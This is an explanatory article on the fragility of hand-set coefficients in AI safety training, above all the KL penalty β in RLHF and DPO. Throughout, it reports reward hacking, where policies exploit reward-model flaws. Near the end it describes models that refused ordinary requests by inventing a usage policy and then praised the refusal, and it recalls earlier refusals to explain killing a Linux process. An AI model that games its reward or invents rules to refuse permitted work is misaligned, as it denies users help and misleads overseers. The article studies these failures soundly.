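# Hand-Tuned Coefficients in AI Safety Methods: How Fragile They Are and Whether They Can Be Avoided

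## Which numbers in safety methods are set by hand?

A hand-tuned coefficient is a number that a person picks, by judgement or by trial and error, to set how much one aim counts against another when an AI system learns or acts. Many methods for making AI systems safer depend on at least one. The number may limit how far training can move a chat model from its starting point, or set how many points a robot loses for breaking something on the way to its goal. Other hand-set numbers are cut-offs, such as the score above which a filter refuses a request. Behaviour can depend heavily on any of these numbers, and a value that suits one model may not suit the next, so some researchers prefer to learn the number during training or design methods that don't need one.

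### One number in the training of a chat model

Developers usually turn a raw language model into a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train the language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

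The model being trained is called the policy, a general term for any rule that chooses an action for each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat whose policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a chat model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, which is answers that people find useful. Under enough pressure the two come apart. Lambert describes runs in which the score keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Some models learn to write long, confident answers that help nobody more. Others repeat rare word fragments that happen to score well because of a quirk in the reward model. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drift, and the policy's objective becomes:

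average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this last step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To estimate it, a program samples many answers from the trained model, subtracts the reference model's log probability for each answer from the trained model's, and averages the differences. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. An answer that training has made ten times more likely contributes log 10, about 2.3.

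Somebody had to choose β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. A high β keeps the model near its starting point, while a low β lets training move it much further to get a high score. Lambert derives that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a single point higher than another, ideal training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

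Reward scores have no natural scale. If one reward model scores responses from 0 to 10 and another scores them from 0 to 1, the first needs a β ten times as large for the same result. A reader therefore learns very little from "β = 0.1" without knowing the reward scale.

### Exchange rates, levels and solver settings

β is an exchange rate. It gives the cost of one unit of drift in points of reward. Any coefficient, or weight, does the same job: it multiplies one term of an objective and so sets that term's value against the rest. The side-effect weight λ is another example. It scales a penalty for changing the world in ways that the task did not call for.

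Levels are a different sort of number because they are amounts. A constraint level is the permitted amount of something, measured in its own units, such as at most 25 collisions per episode. A budget is a cap on a running total. A threshold is a cut-off on a score. For example, a filter in front of a chat model may score every request for likely harm and refuse those that score above the threshold. A false positive is then a harmless request that the filter refuses, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

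Such a balance can exist without anyone setting a cut-off by hand. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert traces these refusals to the choice of training data and to deployment settings, such as the standing instructions given to the model.

Solver settings are numbers meant to affect how well training solves a problem, not which problem it solves. They include the step size, which sets how far each update moves the model; the clip range, which limits how much the model's answers can shift in one update; and the number of training steps.

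Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a bad step size means solving the right problem poorly, whereas a bad coefficient means solving the wrong problem. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and all of them missed the target. The fourteen smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, while the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then set the 70% as an explicit constraint and let the coefficient adjust during training, which makes it a Lagrange multiplier. They still had to choose the step size of those adjustments, but 15 of 20 values on the same grid hit the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep might find a coefficient that works. The experiment therefore shows that the usable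 range is narrow on one toy task, but not how narrow it is elsewhere.

Solver settings are also harder to distinguish from other hand-set numbers than the definition suggests. If quality peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the quality of the final model depends on the number of training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schemes. One replaces the reference model with the current policy at intervals, and the other keeps the original reference while dividing β by 2, then 3, and so on. Both schemes have the same best policy if every stage of training runs to completion, but in practice the replacement scheme did better. The interval between replacements also mattered, although it looks like a scheduling detail.

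| Safety method | Number | Kind | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in RLHF | β | Exchange rate | Training exploits flaws in the reward model | The model barely changes and learns little |
| Side-effect penalty | λ | Exchange rate | The agent causes avoidable damage | The agent does nothing useful |
| Refusal filter | Harm score above which it refuses | Level | More false positives | More false negatives |
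| Constrained training | Permitted amount, such as 25 collisions per episode | Level | The agent misses the level or fails at its task | The agent meets the level and still does harm |
| Constrained training | Step size of the Lagrange multiplier | Solver setting | The penalty grows too slowly to meet the level in time | The penalty may swing without settling |
| RLHF | Number of training steps | Solver setting | The model learns little | The score rises while quality falls |

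### Sensitivity and fragility

Sensitivity is how much the outcome changes when a number changes. Fragility is the tendency of a value that works in one setting to fail in another without warning. A thermostat's target temperature is very sensitive, since raising it from 70°F to 90°F makes a room unbearable. But it isn't fragile, because everyone knows what 70°F will do and it does the same in every house. If the owner could set only the minutes of heating per hour, that number would be fragile, because twenty minutes might suit a small flat in April and leave a large house freezing in January. A very sensitive number can still be safe to use if people know its effect and the effect is the same in other settings.

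A setting can also tolerate a wide range of values on each task while few values work across tasks, which is more misleading than the reverse. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from small control tasks with DQN, an algorithm that learns by estimating the long-run value of each action. Many step sizes worked on a pole-balancing task, and many worked on a task of steering around puddles, but hardly any worked on both. A researcher who varied the step size on either task alone would have concluded that it scarcely mattered. A close relative of DQN looked reliable with settings tuned for each task, but when it used one group of settings for all six tasks, it did worse than random action on two of them.

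Terms differ between authors here. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define a "sensitive" algorithm as one that needs much tuning for each new environment, which is closer to fragility as defined above. (A hyperparameter is any number that someone fixes before training.) Their measure is a subtraction:

average score with the best settings for each environment − best average score with one group of settings for all environments

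A result of zero on this measure means that a single configuration works as well in every case as tuning for each case separately. Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, a training algorithm also common in RLHF, in more than 4.3 million runs on simulated robots. They tested several ways of automatically rescaling PPO's internal quantities, which many practitioners expected to make tuning easier. The variants that improved PPO's score after tuning also made it more dependent on tuning.

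*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of how well good settings carry over between tasks for policies that learn from recorded data. In its continuous-control tasks, the three most influential hyperparameters usually accounted for more than half of the measured association between settings and scores, but which hyperparameters were most influential often changed from task to task. Omi, Bae and colleagues also built default settings from the middle of the range that had worked on other tasks, and tested them on 25 environments that they had not used to choose the settings. These defaults scored 0.70, compared with 0.47 for standard library defaults and 0.93 for full tuning, so they captured about half of the benefit of tuning.

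All these experiments concern games and simulated robots, not safety methods. Each run ends with a score that shows whether the setting has failed, and safety work often lacks such a score. For example, if a side-effect weight is too low in a new environment, the task reward may still look excellent.

### What "parameter-free" can mean

A parameter-free method, in the strict sense, has no number for anyone to choose. For example, an agent that cannot send email needs no weight on the harm of sending it.

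More often the phrase means that a rule or some data sets the number. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions a common practice in RLHF of adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The developer then picks the target by hand instead of β, which may be an improvement because the target is easier to interpret and check.

The third use is the least helpful because it hides the number inside the formula. If a designer writes the objective as "reward minus drift", β is not shown but still has a value of 1, in whatever units the reward model uses. Hidden numbers can be harmless. Reinforcement learning ordinarily shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but RLHF implementations usually fix that factor at 1, so Lambert can omit it from the formula. This loses nothing when a chat answer receives a single reward for the whole text, as it normally does. The same reasoning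 does not apply to β, which still determines how much drift counts against reward.

Optimisation theory has the most careful definitions of "parameter-free", but even there, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Fully Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization*, the term "does not imply freeness from all parameters". They call a method partially parameter-free if the user need not know some property of the problem but must still supply an input that meets a condition nobody can verify, such as being a lower bound on the distance to the solution. A fully parameter-free method still takes a few inputs, but none has to meet such a condition, and poor choices only slightly worsen performance. Attia and Koren (2024), in *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, prove that a simple search over step sizes can qualify as fully parameter-free. They also prove that no method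 can both qualify and nearly match a well-tuned one in one standard setting, where the algorithm receives only noisy gradients (the directions of steepest change) and never the value of the objective.

These theorems concern solver settings, and their reasoning does not extend to exchange rates such as β. An algorithm can search for a step size by checking which run scores better on the objective. A search for β that used only the proxy reward would always favor zero, because a penalty can only lower the highest reachable reward. Someone must supply another measure of success before an algorithm can choose β.

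### Why these numbers escape notice

Papers typically show the coefficient as a Greek letter in the main text and give the details elsewhere. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a chat model to be both helpful and harmless, describes in an appendix its KL coefficient, a second coefficient on imitation of ordinary text, and its clipping rule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also uses an appendix for its tests of the β schedule and the replacement interval. Patterson and colleagues, whose paper is about hyperparameters, print their chosen settings as a configuration file near the end.

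Differences in notation also make coefficients harder to compare. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, while the more usual formula multiplies only the KL divergence by β. A β of 0.5 in the paper is equivalent to a β of 1 in the usual formula, so a reader who copies 0.5 into the usual formula unknowingly halves the KL penalty.

Many papers also report one value without a sweep, which tests a range of values. Adkins and colleagues count 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in its successor Rainbow, and observe that many published results rest on a mix of default settings and informal hand-tuning. Even a sweep can mislead if each setting is run only a few times. Patterson and colleagues simulated thousands of papers that tuned and ranked four algorithms. On one simple task, 47% of the simulated papers got the order wrong with three runs per setting,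 and 22% still did with thirty.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that hand-set coefficients make developers less accountable. Anyone can see that the requirement has changed when a developer raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers, but lowering the coefficient on unsafe answers also loosens the requirement and looks like routine tuning. Tuning can also change which method appears better. When Omi and colleagues properly tuned existing algorithms on 49 shared datasets, two of them swapped places in the ranking. If a safety method's inventors tune it carefully but leave a rival at its defaults, the comparison may reflect little more than the difference in tuning.

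## Why can a small change in a weight change behaviour so much?

The KL penalty and the side-effect penalty share one mathematical form. In both cases, training looks for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

f(x) + c × g(x)

Here x stands for everything that training can adjust, f measures failure at the task, g measures the unwanted thing, and c is the coefficient. Mathematicians call the expression a weighted sum. Maximising reward minus a penalty is the same problem with the sign flipped.

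A developer with a requirement usually wants to make f as small as possible while keeping g at or below some level ε, and hopes that minimising the weighted sum with a suitable c is equivalent. Boyd and Vandenberghe give half of the justification in *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook. Any solution of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, which means that nothing else does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The Pareto optimal outcomes make up the trade-off curve, so every positive c leads to some point on that curve. However, some points on the curve may not correspond to any c.

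### An example in which no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues show the failure with a single variable x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that meets the constraint. For ε = 0.5, this is arcsin 0.5, or about 0.524.

The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative is negative over this range, so its graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the solution depends only on whether c is below or above 1.

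| c | Solution x | sin x (at most 0.5 allowed) | cos x (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.571 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.571 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wanted | 0.524 | 0.5 | 0.866 |

Doubling c from 0.4 to 0.8 changes nothing, but a 2% change near 1 turns total disregard of the requirement into excessive obedience. At exactly c = 1 the two ends tie, and the wanted point still loses to both. Theory suggests using the Lagrange multiplier for this problem, which is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.577. This doesn't help as a fixed coefficient, because it puts the top of the arch at the wanted point, x = 0.524, which then has the worst score of any point.

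Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova blames much of the difficulty on researchers who treat problems with several objectives as if they had one.

### The weight sets a slope

The reason is easier to see on a graph with g on the horizontal axis, f on the vertical axis and a point for every achievable outcome. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −c, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it only just touches the achievable outcomes. If the trade-off curve bows smoothly towards the origin, the line touches it where the curve's slope is also −c. Changing c tilts the line and moves the point of contact smoothly along the curve.

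In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. The line can rest only on one end of the curve or the other, and a small change in c near 1 moves it between them. In general, whatever the coefficient, a weighted sum can reach only the points of the curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies this argument to language models trained on several rewards with fixed weights, and predicts such bulges because a model's parameters affect its rewards in highly non-linear ways. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach every optimal trade-off when one model learns several tasks. It is harder to tell whether a particular training run has a bulge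 where it matters. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking would require knowing the curve around the wanted level, which would mean having already solved the constrained problem.

If f and g are both convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, the curve is convex too, and a suitable coefficient exists for essentially every achievable level of g. That coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that it equals the slope of the curve at the wanted level, with the sign reversed. It is therefore the rate at which f would improve if the developer allowed slightly more of g.

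If f = (1 − x)² and g = x², the weighted sum f + cg is smallest at x = 1/(1 + c). Holding g to 0.25 takes c = 1, while holding it to 0.01 takes c = 9. The limit on g isn't enough to determine c, because c also depends on the slope of the trade-off curve between f and g at that limit. For a neural network, nobody knows that slope until several training runs have traced out that part of the curve.

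Since c fixes a slope, the outcome moves furthest where the slope of the curve barely changes. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, derive a formula for this movement. For one variable and one penalty it reduces to:

change in g per unit of c = −(slope of g)² / (curvature of the weighted sum)

In the example above, raising c from 1 to 1.1 lowers g from 0.25 to about 0.227, but raising it from 9 to 9.1 lowers g only from 0.0100 to 0.0098. As the curvature approaches zero, the change grows without limit.

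### Straight stretches and ties

In reinforcement learning, a result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) implies that the trade-off curve never bulges the wrong way if the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose at random. But according to the same paper, tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a weight to the behaviour it produces. A curve without bulges can still have straight stretches, and a line with the same slope as a straight stretch touches all of it at once.

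Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two posts and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must move to one of the posts, and from a post it can either stay or return to the base. An agent that chooses each move by tossing a fair coin spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

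Now suppose the agent instead earns one point per step at the base, λ₁ points at the first post and λ₂ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy goes to that post and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the coin toss over any other policy. Raising λ₁ from 0.99 to 1.01 while λ₂ stays lower therefore changes the best policy from returning to the base as often as possible to staying at the first post permanently.

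*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a more general version of this for language models. Wherever two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to the other. Both results concern policies that maximise reward exactly. With a KL penalty, the policy shifts continuously instead of jumping, but the shift is very sharp when the penalty's coefficient β is small.

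### Units, uneven effects and several weights at once

The right β depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying the reward by 10 without changing β makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows how ordinary training code can weaken the penalty unintentionally. Many RLHF programs divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, to keep training stable. The effective coefficient is then β times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, the effective coefficient falls by three quarters, even though β in the configuration file hasn't changed.

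GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, makes the adjustment separately for each prompt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between subtracting the average reward, which only shifts the zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much reward counts relative to the penalty on drift. When all the answers to a prompt score almost alike, the division magnifies tiny differences in reward, so the penalty becomes weaker by comparison.

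Rescaling the penalised quantity causes the same problem. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explores an environment with holes it should avoid. The method's theory bases the coefficient on the desired accuracy, but in the experiments the scale of the cost mattered more. When the experimenters lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar behaviour.

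Even with every scale fixed, equal changes in a coefficient rarely have equal effects. In the classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, raising the coefficient a thousandfold from 0.0001 to 0.1 moved the average probability by about 0.2 percentage points, whereas raising it from 1 to 2.15 moved it by almost 21 points. The version with an adjustable multiplier showed that the right value for the 70% target was about 1.83. *SURF* (2026) treats this unevenness as a speed. As the weight changes steadily, the solution moves slowly along some parts of the trade-off curve and quickly along others. The method picks unevenly spaced weights to get evenly spaced results.

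Several penalties are harder to tune than one because the effect of each coefficient depends on the others. In the patrol example with λ₁ = 1.5, the agent stays at the first post if λ₂ is 1.4 but settles at the second if λ₂ is 1.6. The coefficients must therefore be tuned together. Trying every combination of seven values per coefficient takes seven training runs for one coefficient and 343 for three.

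### Seven training runs for one target

Ramirez and colleagues recorded every step of one such search. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while a penalty switched off some of its connections, and they wanted 50% of the connections to remain, give or take one percentage point. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Each later run used the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest coefficient that had left too many connections and the lowest that had left too few. The next four runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0% and 46.9%, and the seventh, at a coefficient of 0.221, left 50.5%.

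This was a fairly easy case. The share of connections fell steadily as the coefficient rose, so each result showed whether to raise or lower it next, and sparsity training of this kind took about eight minutes a run. Missing the target also did little visible harm. Ramirez and colleagues say performance suffered in the sparsest network, but all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of their training examples correctly. The experiment is better evidence of how much work it takes to find a good coefficient than of how much harm a poor one does.

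The search repeated an earlier one in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which also tried a larger image-recognition network. In that network, more than 80% of the connections survived across several orders of magnitude of the coefficient, and then the share dropped suddenly below 40%. Repeatedly halving the search range would locate the drop quickly, but finding a coefficient that keeps 50% of the connections, if one exists, might take many more runs.

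### When moderate tuning is good enough

Many practitioners would reply that they try a few values, get a model they are happy with and move on. Ramirez and colleagues accept that this often works. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) goes further, showing that on convex problems no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to completion. Its experiments suggest that more elaborate methods add little for neural networks either. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* objects that the convex theory cannot explain those experiments, because neural networks are not convex. That objection is fair, but the experiments still show that weighted sums can do well in practice where no theorem guarantees it.

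Changing a coefficient has little effect on behaviour where the trade-off curve bends sharply, because lines of many different slopes all touch the curve near the same point. Such a point is called a knee, and Giovannelli and colleagues discuss one definition of it as the point that is optimal for the largest number of weights. For example, a robot might be able to avoid most breakages by taking a short detour, but avoid the last few only by standing still. It would take the detour and accept the few remaining breakages under a wide range of side-effect weights. If the developer can tolerate no breakages, however, none of the weights in that range are suitable.

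Tuning is also easier when the requirement barely conflicts with the main objective. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) analyses a penalty on the square of the violation, ρ × (violation)². The remaining violation is the true multiplier divided by 2ρ. With ρ = 10, a multiplier of 0.1 leaves a violation of 0.005, while a multiplier of 10 leaves 0.5. In ordinary statistics, the multipliers shrink towards zero as data accumulate if the constraint holds for the process that generated the data, so moderate values of ρ work well. According to the paper, this reasoning may fail in deep learning, where a model can have far more parameters than there are observations.

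Finally, changing a coefficient can have little effect on a score even when it greatly changes the penalised quantity. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks, with a penalty for switching between specialised parts of the model.

| Coefficient | Tasks completed | Switches per episode (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2% | 36 |
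| 0.01 | 90.6% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 93.8% | 8 |
| 0.10 | 91.4% | 5 |
| 0.20 | 87.5% | 3 |

The success rate varied by only about three points for weights between 0.01 and 0.10, so a developer who cared only about success could have picked almost any weight in that range. But the number of switches fell by three quarters over the same range. A developer who had to keep switches below ten per episode would have found 0.01 unacceptable, and could not have learned this from the success rate.

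## How much does the strength of the KL penalty matter?

For the KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, so anyone can calculate how behaviour should change with β before training a model. For a given prompt, the formula is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its proxy reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

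### One exploit at several strengths

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.999 and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model with probability 0.001. The reward model gives the honest answer a score of 1 and the exploit a score of 3. The odds of the exploit against the honest answer are then (0.001/0.999) × exp(2/β), which gives the results below. KL is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

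| β | Exploit's share of answers | Average proxy reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 13% | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 1.88 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.91 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 3.00 | 6.9 |

The switch is sharp because the exploit's odds depend exponentially on 1/β. The logarithm of the odds is 2/β − 6.9, where 2/β comes from the exploit scoring two points more and 6.9 is subtracted because the exploit is rare. The two terms cancel at β ≈ 0.29, and one answer or the other dominates unless they nearly balance. The exploit's share rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.42 to 0.22.

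Rarer exploits go from rare to dominant at a lower β, and more abruptly. If the reference model gave the exploit only once in a million answers, it would make up 0.3% of the trained model's answers at β = 0.25 and about 90% at β = 0.125. A developer who tested β = 0.25 on a few hundred prompts would probably see one exploit or none, and might reasonably conclude that halving β was safe.

The formula describes a model trained to completion. In practice, the model learns from sampled answers, often about eight per prompt, so it may take a long time to sample a very rare exploit. A low β can therefore look harmless in a short run but let the model learn the exploit in a longer one.

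### How developers have set β

One early approach was to adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* credits this approach to Ziegler and colleagues, who trained language models on human preferences in 2019. The program raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. In the example above, a target of 0.5 nats would lead to a β of about 0.4.

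But such a target doesn't carry over well between methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves a policy only about 10 nats from the reference model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), nine training methods reached their best results at between 27 and 45 nats, so a target of 10 nats would have stopped all nine well before their best point. KL also adds up over the words of an answer, so a target that suits short summaries may be too strict for long essays.

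InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe, combined the KL penalty with a second weighted term that rewarded the model for imitating ordinary text, so developers had two coefficients to set. Other developers try several values of β and then keep one fixed. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 on two small language models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They chose 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a tenfold difference between models of similar size. Each model had its own reward model, so part of the difference may come from the scale of the rewards.

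The grid used by Ono and colleagues has a gap between 0.01 and 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments with the same Pythia model, the same task of summarising Reddit posts and the same large reward model as judge, but with a search over β between 0.03 and 0.08. Ordinary training with a KL penalty produced summaries that beat the human-written ones 62% of the time, compared with 21% for Ono and colleagues. β can't explain the whole difference, because the experiments with the 62% win rate also used more than twice as many preference judgements and a different learning rate. But in the two-answer example, the whole switch from 10% to 90% happens within a factor of two in β, so a coarse grid can miss it.

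### β without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model, yet it still needs β. The method turns the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be:

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

DPO then makes the usual assumption about preferences, which is that people choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The term containing Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Only the policy and the reference model remain, and training can adjust the policy directly to predict the recorded choices:

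loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

An answer's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how much more likely training has made it. β sets how far the policy must drift from the reference to express a preference. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the gap in reward is log 9, about 2.2. To express that gap, the policy must multiply the odds of A against B by 9 at β = 1, by 81 at β = 0.5 and by about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

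If each pair of answers has only one judgement, the data look like unanimous preferences. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios widens, so β slows the model's drift from the reference model but doesn't stop it. A variant called IPO instead aims for a fixed gap of 1/β. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences", which introduced IPO, argues that DPO doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint and that a fixed gap does.

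*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of the KL penalty (β) on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. For all three methods, quality first rose and then fell as a weaker penalty let the models drift further from their starting point. With weak penalties, the models peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and further training made them worse.

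The same β also had different effects in different models. The smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between summary quality and either the training loss or the model's accuracy at predicting preferences, so a developer would have had to choose β by judging the outputs directly.

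### Does the penalty protect the true goal?

Asking people about every stage of every training run is expensive, so researchers often use a strong "gold" model instead. The gold model labels the data used to train a weaker proxy reward model. The policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model then scores the results.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. When they trained with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, the gold score closely followed a simple curve:

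gold score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls as the policy drifts from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the curve, much like stopping training early. If this is right, the choice of β still matters a great deal, because some points on the curve are much better than others, but a developer could do equally well by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment.

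The penalty also raised the proxy score at each distance without raising the gold score, making the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and warn that their result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". Their training algorithm, PPO, limits each update, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

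In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, of a larger gold judge. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the smaller judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking when scored by the gold judge.

Even the strongest of these penalties may have been too weak to test the idea properly. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which measures rewards in standard deviations. At β = 0.1, one standard deviation of extra reward could therefore still multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000, compared with about 7 at β = 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that weights in a commonly used range can fail, but it doesn't show whether a much larger weight would have helped.

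Results from Ono and colleagues also suggest that a tuned β doesn't replace early stopping. At β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed. At β = 0.01, the value they chose for Pythia 1B, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries reached 56% during training but ended at 21%. They also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and the model's win rate fell from 38% at the start to 27% at the end, even with the best β from their sweep.

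The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes runs on AlpacaFarm with and without it:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

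All the runs used early stopping, based on the win rate during training. If a KL penalty had only the same effect as early stopping, it should have added little here, but it added between four and nine percentage points. Tuning may explain part of this gain, because the experimenters picked the best of several β values for the penalised runs. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict equivalence between the penalty and early stopping.

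How much the penalty helps also seems to depend on how easily the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. In one experiment in the same paper, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems. Training with this judge took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9% without a KL penalty and to 55.5% with one. When a rule-based program checked the answers instead, the trained model reached about 72% or 73% with or without the penalty. This may help explain why some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers.

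All these studies rely on a gold model that can make mistakes. Elsewhere in the work by Liu and colleagues, policies learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them and then praise the refusal, and the gold judge gave these answers high scores. A sweep of β that relied on such a judge could therefore lead researchers to choose a value that only looks safe.

### When no value of β is high enough

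*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that, under some conditions, even a very strong KL penalty gives no protection. It treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and the result depends on how often the reference model's answers produce extreme errors. An error is heavy-tailed, like the distribution of personal fortunes, if the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the distribution of human heights.

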